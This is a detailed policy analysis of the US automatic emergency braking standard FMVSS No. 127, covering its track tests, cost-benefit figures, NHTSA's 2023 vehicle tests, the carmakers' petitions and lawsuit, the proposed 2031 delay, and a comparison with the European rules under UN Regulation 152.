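NHTSA can choose any value within these ranges, so a manufacturer has to be sure its cars pass at all of them. Updated NCAP uses the same top speeds, but its list of test conditions is fixed, and a car that fails can still be sold, without the check mark.

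Cars must avoid the vehicle in front at up to 62 mph only when the driver brakes as well. For a driver who does nothing, like the two in the Mach-Es, the limit is 50 mph. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate* gives the 62 mph limit without mentioning that the driver must also brake.

In the runs with braking, a machine presses the brake pedal to test whether AEB adds enough force when a driver brakes too gently. At 0.4 g, a car needs 98 metres to stop from 62 mph, so braking must start about 3.5 seconds before impact. The machine waits a second after the warning before pressing the pedal, so a car that added no force would have to warn 4.5 seconds before impact, earlier than most drivers would tolerate on a busy road. A car that adds force stops in a shorter distance and can warn later.

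A run towards a stopped vehicle at 50 mph, with no braking by the driver, goes as follows:

1. The test team places a dummy car in the middle of the lane with its rear towards the test car. The dummy can survive being hit, and it has the size, colours and radar reflections of a real car, so that both camera and radar should recognise it.
2. The driver takes the test car above 6 mph for at least a minute, so that the AEB system can initialise, and then approaches the dummy.
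3. The measured part begins five seconds before the car would hit the dummy. The distance is the closing speed multiplied by five seconds, which at 50 mph is 111 metres. From here the driver holds the speed to within 1 mph and the car's path to within 0.3 metres.
4. When the warning light and sound have both come on, the driver lifts off the accelerator within half a second and does not brake or steer.
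5. The run ends when the car has stopped short of the dummy, which is a pass, or has touched it, which is a failure.

NHTSA calculates that a car braking at 0.7 g must start braking 37 metres from the dummy, about 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit it. That leaves a little over three seconds from the start of the run to identify the dummy, warn the driver and start braking. The regulation requires only that the car avoid touching the dummy, and does not specify when or how hard it must brake.

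The tests can also be run with adaptive cruise control on, at any setting, and the car then need not sound a warning. A car whose cruise control ignores stationary vehicles can still pass if AEB stops it. Ford's cut-off at 62 mph and above would not affect these runs, because those in which the driver does not brake go no faster than 50 mph.

The test track makes detection easier than it is on most roads. It is dry and straight, with a high-grip surface, and NHTSA does not test in rain or fog or when the car is heading into a low sun. No bridge, gantry or sign can be over the lane, and no other object can be within 7.4 metres of the car's path. A car could therefore pass with a filter that would not work among the many stationary objects on a busy road.

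### Pedestrians by day and night

In the pedestrian tests, the car must avoid contact without any help from the driver. Testers use dummies with moving legs and vary which part of the car's front would hit them. An overlap of 50 per cent means the middle of the front, and 25 per cent means a quarter of the way in from the side.

| Pedestrian | Overlap | Test car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
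| Adult crossing from the right at 3 mph | 25% | 6 to 37 mph | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 3 mph | 50% | 6 to 37 mph | Day, and night with low and high beams |
| Adult running from the left at 5 mph | 50% | 6 to 37 mph | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind two parked cars at 3 mph | 50% | 6 to 31 mph | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane, facing away | 25% | 6 to 34 mph | Day, and night with low and high beams |
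| Adult walking ahead in the lane at 3 mph | 25% | 6 to 40 mph | Day, and night with low and high beams |

The child test is probably the hardest of these in daylight. The sides of the parked cars are at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the test car's path, and at 3 mph the child covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. A car travelling at 31 mph must begin full braking at 0.8 g about 0.9 seconds before it would hit the child. That leaves roughly 0.7 seconds to recognise the child and build brake pressure. NHTSA (2024) corrected this test in November 2024 because it could be harder than intended with very narrow cars.

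The night tests matter most for the number of lives the rule can save. In 2019, 77 per cent of the pedestrians killed by the front of a light vehicle died in the dark. The night tests take place at 0.2 lux or less, about the light of a full moon, and the day tests at 2,000 lux or more. No test covers the levels in between, including street lighting, under which 40 per cent of those pedestrians died. A car that can detect a test dummy with its headlights alone should usually manage under street lamps, although glare and patchy light cause other problems.

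The tests leave a larger gap at high speeds. Low beams reach far enough for the tests, since a car needs only 21 metres to stop from 40 mph at 0.8 g. But 47 per cent of the pedestrians killed in 2019 died on roads with a limit of 45 mph or more, where many drivers would be going faster than the highest test speed.

Advocacy groups asked for tests with cyclists and people in wheelchairs. The regulation's definition of AEB mentions "road users", and some carmakers wanted NHTSA to change this to "pedestrians" to avoid confusion. NHTSA kept "road users" but explained that the term creates no requirements beyond the tests. It wants more research before it proposes requirements covering road users the tests leave out.

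### Two tests for needless braking

The standard has two tests in which the car should not brake hard. Both take place in daylight at 50 mph.

In one test, the car drives over a steel plate lying flat in its lane, like those road crews use to cover trenches. The plate is 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. A radar that cannot measure height may register it as a stopped car. In the other test, the car drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart, which leaves an ordinary car about 1.3 metres on each side. This test exposes systems that misjudge whether an object is in the car's path, as the simulated cars did when they braked for vehicles parked at the kerb.

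In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's braking produces. NHTSA runs each test with and without driver braking. In the runs with braking, the driver releases the accelerator 2.1 seconds before reaching the plate or the gap, and the machine presses the brake pedal 1.1 seconds before. These runs check whether the system mistakes an ordinary touch on the brakes for an emergency and adds force.

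A car may still slow noticeably and pass the test. Braking at just under 0.25 g for two seconds cuts its speed by about 11 mph. Some of the Tesla owners complained of braking that would have stayed within the limit, such as a loss of 10 mph over two seconds. The limit is better suited to catching the violent stops most likely to cause a rear-end crash.

Neither test resembles the railway crossings and low structures that set off the Rogue's brakes, or includes the shadows that Tesla owners complained about. NHTSA acknowledged in its proposal that two tests could not rule out needless braking and described them as a minimum. It expected manufacturers to prevent other needless braking themselves, because they had shown with earlier technologies that they have a strong incentive to avoid false alarms. It also said that a car that brakes falsely too often may have a safety defect. NHTSA considered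 two alternatives to the tests, having manufacturers document their development process or having cars store data, but the standard requires neither.

NHTSA's reasoning is sound about track tests, which cannot measure how often a car brakes for nothing on the road. But it leaves false activations to the defect process, which has produced no result on the Rogue since 2019. The standard sets no limit on the rate of false activations and does not require manufacturers to report it, although ODI had to ask Honda for that kind of figure. A carmaker that struggles with the no-contact tests can make its system more sensitive, and only the two false-activation tests and the fear of a recall discourage it from doing so.

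### The duty to brake at 90 mph

The standard requires AEB to operate at any speed between 6 and 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and between 6 and 45 mph when a crash with a pedestrian is imminent. It requires AEB to avoid contact only in the track tests. Above 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver brakes, the car must still brake but may hit the vehicle ahead.

| | Must warn and brake | Must avoid contact |
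|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | 6 to 90 mph | Up to 50 mph |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes | 6 to 90 mph | Up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrian | 6 to 45 mph | Up to 31 to 40 mph, depending on the test |
| Light | Day and dark | Vehicles by day only, pedestrians by day and in some tests at night |

NHTSA calls the first duty an equipment requirement. It sets no minimum speed reduction and comes with no track test, because the dummies can be driven, and can survive being hit, only up to certain speeds. A worked example from the agency shows what it expects to gain. A car that can just stop from 50 mph must detect a stopped vehicle at 37 metres. If it is doing 90 mph and brakes at the same distance with the same 0.7 g, it still hits the vehicle, but at 74 mph. According to the injury curve NHTSA used, this cuts the risk of a death from almost 20 per cent to 6.8 per cent. (The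 76 per cent that the NTSB cited for a 74 mph impact covers serious injuries as well as deaths.)

At 70 mph, a common speed on the highways where Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, the same car would strike a stopped vehicle at about 49 mph. That would have made many of those crashes less deadly but would not have prevented them. In 2019, 38 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes involving the front of a light vehicle happened on roads with a speed limit of 65 mph or more.

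The proposal had no upper speed limit for this requirement, and carmakers objected strongly. Honda warned that sensors locate distant objects less accurately, so a system could mistake a car in the next lane for one in its own lane. Several companies predicted more false activations at high speed, and the Alliance warned that hard braking could make a car unstable. It also argued that a requirement without a test is not objective, as standards must be under the Safety Act.

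NHTSA pointed out that many cars already had AEB that worked at very high speeds, as their owners' manuals showed:

| Model | Top speed at which AEB works |
|---|---|
| Hyundai Palisade, 2023 | 124 mph |
| Toyota Prius Prime, 2022 | 112 mph |
| Tesla Model 3 Dual Motor, 2018 | 93 mph |
| Ford Bronco, 2021 | 75 mph |
| Volvo S60, 2021 | 71 mph |

The duty has some force, since the Bronco and the S60 on the list would not meet it. NHTSA set an upper limit of 90 mph in the final rule because the highest speed limit in the country is 85 mph. It chose 45 mph for pedestrians because people can move in any direction and the system has to distinguish someone about to step into the road from someone staying on the pavement. On the legal point, the agency cited a 1975 appeals court ruling and earlier standards that require equipment without testing its performance.

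Enforcing the duty will be harder than enforcing the track tests. NHTSA intends to rely on visual observation, manufacturers' own test results and other information it can request. A system that never brakes above 70 mph would clearly break the rule, but one that brakes weakly or very late at 85 mph would be hard to fault, because the text does not say how hard or how early it must brake. The track tests give some protection, because a manufacturer whose system passes them would have to weaken it on purpose to make it perform poorly at higher speeds.

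The requirement also applies only in the weather and surroundings specified for the tests. NHTSA had proposed that AEB should work in all environments, but carmakers asked how they could certify that. Under the final text, a system can shut down in heavy rain without breaking the rule. In 2019, 72 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes happened under clear skies, so the weather limit alone does not exclude most of them.

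The standard tests braking for vehicles only in daylight, although 43 per cent of those fatal crashes happened in the dark. When the agency ran the same stopped-vehicle test in the dark in 2023, four of the six cars gave nearly the same results as in daylight. This is plausible for cars that rely on radar, but less reassuring for cars that use only cameras or, like Ford's, need the camera to confirm what the radar detects.

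### Benefits and costs

NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It based this on the estimated speeds of striking vehicles in real crashes rather than on speed limits. An injury curve converts the speed at impact into a probability of death or injury, so a crash that AEB slows but does not prevent counts as a partial benefit. The agency also allowed for variation in when cars brake, to bring its idealised track results closer to road conditions.

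The 362 lives are about 6 per cent of the 5,867 lost in 2019 in the two kinds of crash the rule addresses. The full saving will take years to arrive, because only cars built after the deadline have to comply and cars stay on the road for well over a decade.

The benefit to pedestrians is less certain. NHTSA cited an IIHS estimate that pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent, about three times the reduction that PARTS later found for pedestrians and cyclists together. The standard requires night tests, which the cars PARTS studied did not have to pass, so it may bring a larger reduction. But the PARTS result suggests that good performance in tests with dummies has been hard to reproduce on the road.

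The agency puts the cost at $354 million a year in 2020 dollars:

| Item | Share of new vehicles | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 100% | $282 million |
| A second sensor (radar) | 5% | $72 million |

NHTSA assumed in its proposal that software alone would be enough, and it added the radar after carmakers disagreed. The total comes to roughly $23 per vehicle, based on about 15.5 million new light vehicles a year. The software accounts for about $18 of that, and the radar costs about $90 for each vehicle that needs one.

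NHTSA values each life saved at $11.6 million and estimates the benefits at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion for each year's new vehicles, depending on the discount rate. That is 17 to 21 times the cost. The rule costs $550,000 to $680,000 per "equivalent life", a measure that counts injuries as fractions of a death. It would still be worth its cost if NHTSA had overestimated the benefits or underestimated the costs several times over. These estimates don't establish whether carmakers can meet the standard.

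### Could existing cars pass?

NHTSA's main evidence on this is a set of 2023 tests of six new cars in which the driver did not brake. In most cases, the testers made up to five runs at each speed and stopped raising the speed once a car had failed. The table covers daylight runs. A car passes at a given speed only if it avoided the dummy in every run at that speed.

| Car | Stopped vehicle: highest speed passed | Vehicle moving at 12 mph, approached at 43 and 50 mph | Vehicle 12 m ahead braking at 0.5 g, both cars at 50 mph |
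|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid, 2023 | 50 mph | Passed both | Touched it in three of five runs, at 2 to 3 mph |
| Mazda CX-90, 2024 | 37 mph | Passed 43 mph; hit it in one of five runs at 50 mph | Hit it at 13 mph |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5, 2023 | 31 mph | Passed both | Hit it at about 9 mph |
| Ford F-150 Lightning, 2023 | 31 mph | Passed 43 mph only | Hit it at about 8 mph |
| Nissan Pathfinder, 2023 | 31 mph | Failed at 43 mph | Hit it at 17 mph |
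| BMW iX, 2023 | None | Passed both | Avoided it in all five runs |

The BMW's results were the oddest. It avoided the moving and braking vehicles every time, yet hit the stopped one in four of 15 runs at between 6 and 31 mph, barely slowing each time, as if it had not detected it. When the testers set its regenerative braking (which slows an electric car by turning the motor into a generator) to the strongest level, it avoided the stopped vehicle in all 30 runs up to 50 mph. NHTSA reported that strong regenerative braking helped slightly overall. Slightly better braking cannot explain why the car sometimes failed to react at 6 mph, so the difference may be due to chance in what the system detected.

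The Corolla was also the only car to avoid the pedestrian dummy at every speed in every scenario. The others had the most trouble with low beams. The highest speed at which the Pathfinder avoided a dummy standing in the lane was 12 mph, and the F-150 Lightning's was 19 mph, while the standard requires 34 mph. With a dummy walking ahead in the dark, the Pathfinder failed at every speed tested, even with high beams. A car that succeeded at one speed did not necessarily succeed at lower ones, as NHTSA noted that some cars hit the dummy at 6 mph and avoided it at much higher speeds.

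No car met every requirement, but NHTSA argues that the Safety Act lets it set a standard that requires improvements on the cars already for sale. It stressed that the Corolla came closest, although its price was below the market average and Toyota had not designed it for this rule. Manufacturers were also improving quickly. In IIHS's 43.5 mph test with a stopped vehicle, the share of models that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 per cent for model year 2023 to 56 per cent for 2024.

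The tests are better evidence that a car can avoid a collision once than that it can do so every time. A car that fails nearly half the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row at one speed. The Corolla avoided the stopped vehicle in all 60 runs, including those in darkness, which puts its true failure rate below about 5 per cent. A rate below that could still mean failures in a fleet of hundreds of thousands, and the standard applies to every car a manufacturer sells. Carmakers therefore have to design for a margin beyond the tests, and none of the six cars had that margin in every scenario.

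The 2023 runs also did not cover speeds above 50 mph, at which the driver brakes too. In more recent preliminary NCAP tests, model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

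## The carmakers' challenge to the US rule and the proposed delay to 2031

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider FMVSS No. 127 within weeks of its publication in May 2024. When the agency refused most of their requests, their trade association sued. No court has ruled on the standard. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give manufacturers two more years to comply, citing cars that cannot avoid contact every time, a problem it had played down in 2024.

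### The petitions of June 2024

Anyone has 45 days to ask NHTSA to reconsider a new rule, and must explain why compliance is impracticable, unreasonable or against the public interest. Four petitioners did so: the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus, which builds about 30 cars a year. Hyundai sent a letter giving its views.

They objected mainly to the no-contact requirement. They argued that current cars could not meet it reliably, and that carmakers would have to make AEB brake earlier, which would cause more braking for nothing. The Alliance and Volkswagen also thought that NHTSA had underestimated the cost, and they wanted drivers to be able to switch AEB off, as the European rules allow.

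NHTSA answered on 26 November 2024 in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). It corrected one test, clarified the warning requirements and refused nearly every other request.

### Can a car avoid contact every time?

The Alliance used NHTSA's own tests to argue against the rule. Even the Toyota Corolla, the best of the six cars the agency tested in 2023, made contact in at least one run. The Alliance also cited NHTSA research at 10 to 25 mph in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If the same variation occurred at 50 mph, a car timed to stop just short of the target at 0.7 g could brake 0.15 seconds late and hit it at about 15 mph. Carmakers would therefore have to design their cars to brake earlier than the test requires.

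NHTSA repeated that it could adopt the standard even if no existing car passed every test. It relied on *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), in which a federal appeals court held that the agency may set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology. NHTSA refused to lower the top test speeds and kept the 12-metre minimum gap in the test where the car ahead brakes. It noted that one 2022 model had avoided contact in every run with a 40-metre gap.

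The petitioners also wanted the rule to allow a car some failures, for example by requiring it to pass five runs out of seven. NHTSA's existing standard for brakes allows up to six attempts in some tests. The Alliance argued that conditions vary too much to judge a car on one run. It said that hot asphalt alone can add 2.5 to 3 metres to the stopping distance because it grips less.

NHTSA said the brake standard allows several attempts because human test drivers need practice to get the best performance from the brakes, whereas software or a machine does the braking in the AEB tests. It added that repeating a run would not correct for a slippery track or badly aimed headlamps, because those conditions would be much the same each time.

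The number of test runs matters to both sides. A car that hits the target in one run out of five has about an 85 per cent chance of passing a test that requires it to avoid the target in five of seven runs. But a car that avoids the target 99 times out of 100 has about a 40 per cent chance of touching it at least once in 50 runs, and the standard sets no limit on how many runs NHTSA can make. The agency promised only to disregard failures caused by worn parts.

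### Would the rule cause more needless braking?

Toyota argued that at higher speeds AEB must act before the software can determine what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change course to avoid a collision themselves. The physics partly supports them, because at 50 mph a driver can still steer around a stopped vehicle for most of a second after AEB has to start braking.

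NHTSA responded that the standard allows a system to withhold braking after a large steering movement or extra pressure on the accelerator, and to release the brakes once the threat has passed, as long as the car passes the track tests. This helps drivers who have already started to steer, but not those who are about to.

Neither side knew how much more often cars would brake for nothing under the rule. NHTSA called the petitioners' predictions speculative because the petitioners had no data on the size of the increase. Its own analysis assumed that false activations would be as common as in existing cars, which nobody had tested. The agency argued that, because the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits. For that to happen, the crashes would have to cancel about 94 per cent of the benefits, which is hard to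 imagine. But this argument supports the rule as a whole better than it supports the no-contact requirement, since a slightly looser standard might keep most of the benefit and cause less needless braking.

NHTSA also expected that by the sixth year about half the fleet would have AEB that met the standard, which would make those cars less likely to run into one that braked suddenly. The rule does not cover heavy lorries, so this doesn't apply to them.

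Part of the dispute was over who had to produce the evidence. NHTSA cited the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which allows an agency to act on incomplete data if it explains its reasoning. Carmakers are better placed than NHTSA to know how often their systems brake falsely. Earlier in 2024 the agency had asked Honda for this kind of information, and Honda had claimed confidentiality for the key answers.

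### Who should answer for false activations?

The Alliance thought it unfair for NHTSA to impose a demanding standard and then treat the resulting false activations as defects. It compared the false activations to the injuries caused by early airbags, which inflated with too much force. NHTSA had dealt with those injuries by changing the airbag standard.

The agency rejected the comparison. Early airbags were dangerous because they had to inflate with great force to meet the original standard, whereas no part of FMVSS No. 127 requires a car to brake for nothing. NHTSA thought a better comparison was with airbag inflators that ruptured and threw out debris, because in those cases manufacturers had failed to meet a demanding standard safely. The agency's argument holds only if carmakers can pass the tests without more false braking, which is in dispute.

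NHTSA also said its defect powers were an effective and workable way to deal with false activations, citing Tesla's 2021 recall and several investigations, including the one into the Honda Accord and CR-V. Tesla's recall supports the claim, but the Honda investigation does not, because the agency had still not announced an outcome two years later.

### Should a light touch count as a failure?

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph), arguing that the agency already tolerated such impacts because the standard does not require AEB to work below that speed. NHTSA disagreed that the two cases were equivalent. It had set the lower limit because some systems that did well at high speed did not work below 10 km/h, and because AEB works poorly in tight spaces such as parking garages. It reasoned that a car that has already detected a threat and is braking should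 be able to finish the stop.

According to NHTSA, a pedestrian hit at up to 5 mph has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury and a 4 per cent chance of a moderate one. The agency calculated that allowing low-speed contact would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9 per cent of the rule's benefits for pedestrians.

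NHTSA's case for forbidding all contact was weaker for collisions between vehicles. The agency admitted that its injury data gave implausible results at low speeds, so it could say that allowing contact would lose some benefit but not how much. A standard that forbade contact with pedestrians but allowed light contact between cars would have met part of the carmakers' request. The Corolla would then have passed every test NHTSA ran in 2023, since its only contacts were with a vehicle, at 3 mph or less. The agency had other reasons for a single strict rule, including the cost of repairing cars and test dummies after each impact.

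### The cost, the off switch and the child test

The Alliance surveyed its members and reported that bringing current systems up to the standard would cost between $200 and $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA had estimated about $23. Based on the agency's estimate of the benefits, the rule would break even at roughly $400 to $490 per vehicle, so the benefits would exceed the cost at the low end of the Alliance's range but not at the high end. NHTSA dismissed the higher figures because they included head-up displays and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), neither of which the standard requires.

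NHTSA's cost estimate assumed that only 5 per cent of new vehicles would need an extra sensor, a figure it drew from a meeting with the supplier Bosch. Bosch then wrote that NHTSA had misunderstood the figure, which was the rough share of Bosch's own US systems that used a single camera. It added that some models might need better sensors, more computing power or better brakes. NHTSA replied that the rule's benefits would still exceed its costs if half of all vehicles needed radar. At the agency's prices, that would raise the annual cost to about $1 billion, less than a sixth of the estimated benefits.

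Volkswagen argued that cars with vacuum-assisted brakes could not meet the standard and that the night tests might require infrared cameras. NHTSA considered existing brakes adequate. It also said that petitioners who listed the hardware needed to pass the tests were in effect conceding that cars could pass them.

To support letting drivers switch AEB off, the Alliance and Volkswagen listed situations in which it could get in the way, such as racetracks, parades and cycling races with support cars. They also offered data from more than 30,000 cars built to UN Regulation No. 152, which sets the European requirements for AEB in cars. Across 12 million trips, 0.2 per cent of the cars, or about 60, had switched AEB off more than ten times. Drivers had switched it off on fewer than 0.005 per cent of trips. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers differ from European ones, and kept the ban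 on the switch. If drivers rarely use the switch, allowing it would lead to few deaths and banning it would inconvenience few people.

The Alliance's clearest success was on the test in which a child steps out from behind parked cars. The Alliance simulated the test with a car only 1.57 metres wide and found that AEB had about 0.35 seconds to recognise the child and begin braking, or 0.15 seconds if every permitted positioning error was unfavourable to the car. NHTSA confirmed that these errors could reduce the gap between the car and the parked vehicles from one metre to 0.75 metres, and rewrote the test so that the gap cannot fall below one metre.

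The Alliance had also used this test to argue that drivers behind could not react in time. At 31 mph, a driver following one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit a car that brakes to a stop. But in this case the car would be braking for a real child. NHTSA added that a driver who kept a safe distance would not hit the braking car.

The table gives NHTSA's answers to other requests.

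| Request | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|
| Define when AEB "operates" and when a crash is "imminent", for the duty to brake at up to 90 mph | Refused. It only deleted "imminent" from the wording for the vehicle track tests, which create an emergency anyway |
| Define a malfunction and add a test for the warning light | Refused. Manufacturers know best what counts as a fault in their own systems |
| Explain how to measure the warning sound | Agreed. NHTSA will compare it with the average noise over five seconds at 62 mph, with the windows closed, beside the driver's right ear |
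| Specify which sounds the car must turn down | Agreed. Everything except other crash-avoidance warnings, so emergency broadcasts too |
| Exempt cars with manual gearboxes from AEB, because they would stall | Refused. The Honda Civic Type R, Ford Bronco and Nissan Z already combine the two |
| Give very small manufacturers more flexibility | Refused. They can apply for a temporary exemption |
| Let the vehicle ahead signal its braking by radio in one test (from the company Autotalks) | Refused. NHTSA had withdrawn its own proposal to require such radios in 2023 |

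### The lawsuit and the freeze

John Bozzella, the president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called NHTSA's reply "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the standard and the November amendments.

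Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. This changed little for the AEB standard, which had taken effect in July 2024. NHTSA (2025) delayed only the November amendments, such as the corrected child test, from 27 January to 20 March 2025, and left the 2029 deadline unchanged.

On 24 February 2025 the Department of Transportation asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the standard. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed four days later. The case was still on hold on 22 April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues, and no ruling has become public since. The pause lets the Alliance keep its challenge pending without the risk of losing, and the government does not have to defend a rule it may change.

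The Department's regulatory agenda for 2026 listed a rulemaking to change the standard's first compliance date and its tests, according to the law firm Sidley. On 23 March 2026 the Department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years to meet the "challenging aspects of the standard".

### The proposal of 24 November 2026

| | Deadline in force | Proposed deadline |
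|---|---|---|
| Most manufacturers | 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2031 |
| Small manufacturers, and companies that complete or alter other firms' vehicles | 1 September 2030 | 1 September 2032 |

NHTSA has only proposed to extend the mandate by two years, although its announcement uses the word "extends". The public can comment under docket number NHTSA-2026-2476 for 60 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register. The agency can then adopt the delay, change it or drop it. Until it issues a final rule, manufacturers have to plan for 2029.

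The proposal would also clarify how far a car may stray from the specified test speed. Small deviations matter because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. A car that can only just stop from 50 mph will hit the target at about 10 mph if it approaches at 51 mph and starts braking at the same distance.

Another change would add procedures to check that a car detects a fault in its AEB and alerts the driver. The Alliance had asked for such a procedure in 2024, when NHTSA declined to put one in the regulation. The agency wrote then that it would typically create an obvious fault, for instance by disconnecting the system's power.

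The announcement does not mention any change to the no-contact requirement, the test speeds or the ban on an off switch. But NHTSA is asking for comments and data on whether the standard is practicable, on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking. In 2024 it rejected the petitioners' requests partly because they had no such data. NHTSA could use convincing figures to justify a weaker standard, but its 2024 reasoning still stands if the petitioners supply none.

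### Has the technology fallen behind?

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". As evidence, the agency cited preliminary NCAP tests in which model year 2025 vehicles had trouble at high speed and in low light. The announcement does not include model names or failure rates, so it does not show whether any car passed every test.

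The IIHS results that NHTSA cited in 2024 suggest rapid progress from a low base, but 44 per cent of the 2024 models still failed to avoid a stopped vehicle in every run at 43.5 mph. The standard requires cars to stop without any help from the driver at up to 50 mph, a speed at which a car has about a third more kinetic energy than at 43.5 mph. Five of the six cars NHTSA tested in 2023 also struggled with the night-time pedestrian tests on low beams.

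The IIHS figures and Morrison's statement could both be right, because they concern different tests. But the 2025 models are weak evidence about 2029. Carmakers had largely designed them before NHTSA published the standard in May 2024, and NCAP will first require the stricter tests for model year 2027. NHTSA never published how many 2025 models it had expected to pass, so outsiders cannot check whether fewer passed than it expected.

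NHTSA also needs to explain why it changed its view. In November 2024 it concluded from its own tests and the IIHS results that manufacturers could comply by 2029. It relied at the time on the *State Farm* ruling, which had gone against NHTSA for revoking a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without adequate reasons. The agency will need to publish its NCAP results in detail if it wants a delay based on them to withstand a challenge from safety groups.

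One such group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary and opposed any weakening of the standard in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group found it remarkable that the industry could not comply in three years when about 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weak evidence that carmakers could comply in time, because a car could meet the 2016 commitment without braking at all above 25 mph. The same is true of IIHS's report, eight days after the proposal, that the commitment's final goal had been met.

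The group also found the delay hard to reconcile with the Department's efforts to speed up the deployment of self-driving vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. The comparison has some merit as a policy argument, but self-driving vehicles often carry far more expensive sensors than ordinary cars, so they do not show that carmakers can meet the standard at the cost NHTSA assumed.

### What two more years could cost

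NHTSA's announcement doesn't estimate how many deaths a delay would cause, but its 2024 figures give an upper limit. It expects the rule to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year once every car complies, which is roughly what one year's new cars would prevent over their whole time on the road. If two years' worth of new cars went without the improvements, there could be up to about 720 more deaths and 49,000 more injuries, spread over the decade or more that the cars remain in use. Manufacturers would save about $700 million by NHTSA's cost estimate, or several billion dollars by the lowest figure in the Alliance's survey.

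The actual loss would probably be smaller, because some manufacturers will meet the standard early, and NCAP will reward those that do. It also depends on how well new cars would perform without the rule. NHTSA calculated the benefits from the difference between the average car in its tests and the best one, the Corolla. If most cars have since caught up with the Corolla, a delay would lead to few extra deaths, but carmakers would hardly need it. If they have not, as Morrison's statement implies, carmakers have a stronger case for more time, but each year of delay would lead to more deaths.

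## The European rules for cars and the Euro NCAP tests

The European Union has required AEB on every new car since July 2024, while carmakers may have until 2031 to comply with the US standard. The European rules came sooner partly because they are less strict. They require a car to avoid a stopped vehicle without the driver's help from up to 42 km/h (26 mph), compared with 80 km/h (50 mph) in the US, and they don't require AEB to work at all above 60 km/h (37 mph).

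### A UN regulation and an EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, determines which vehicles must have AEB and from what date, and UN Regulation No. 152 sets out how well AEB must perform in cars and in vans of up to 3.5 tonnes. The UN regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries write common vehicle rules and recognise one another's approvals. The US is not a party to it.

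Regulation 152 is an "if-fitted" regulation, meaning that it does not itself require anyone to install AEB, but a country can make it compulsory. The EU does so by listing UN regulations in an annex to its own law. A European Commission draft updated that list to the version of Regulation 152 that covers cyclists. Australia plans something similar. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reprints Regulation 152 with its amendments up to January 2026 and would apply it to new models from November 2027 and to all new vehicles a year later.

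The EU introduced the requirement in stages. The dates are listed in *New General Safety Regulation enters into force next month*, published by CLEPA, the trade association of Europe's car-parts suppliers.

| AEB must respond to | New vehicle types | All new cars and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary and moving vehicles | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

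A new type is a model that its maker submits for approval for the first time. Models already on sale had two more years to comply, so a manufacturer could often wait for the next redesign. The US standard has one deadline for both old and new models. The last European step took effect this summer, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

### Approval before sale

American manufacturers certify their own cars, but in Europe a national authority must approve each vehicle type before sale. The manufacturer gives a representative vehicle and a description of the AEB system to a technical service, a testing organisation that works for the authority. The service runs the track tests, reviews the manufacturer's analysis of what happens when a component fails, and simulates a fault in at least one component. Computer simulation can replace some of the vehicle and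 pedestrian track tests, but the manufacturer must carry out at least 30 per cent of them physically.

Approval in one country is valid in the others that apply the regulation. The authority normally checks every two years that the factory still builds the car as approved, and it can withdraw the approval if it does not. Manufacturers must notify the authority of changes that significantly affect how AEB performs, and the authority can require new tests. Nissan would therefore probably have had to notify the authority of a software update like the one it made to the Rogue. In the US, Nissan decided for itself that the update was not a recall.

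European authorities see a manufacturer's evidence before anyone buys the car. But they approve each type based on a few dozen test runs, which cannot show how often thousands of cars will brake for nothing or fail to brake for a stopped lorry.

### What Regulation 152 requires

AEB must be active from 10 to 60 km/h for vehicles ahead, and from 20 to 60 km/h for pedestrians and cyclists, however heavily the car is loaded. According to its introduction, the regulation is meant for vehicles used mainly in urban driving. When the system detects an imminent collision, it must demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², or about 0.5 g.

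If a car is closing on another vehicle too fast to avoid a collision, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it starts emergency braking. If the danger appears too suddenly for that, the warning may come at the same moment as the braking. For pedestrians and cyclists, it may always come at the same moment. The warning must use at least two of sound, light and touch (such as a jerk of the brakes).

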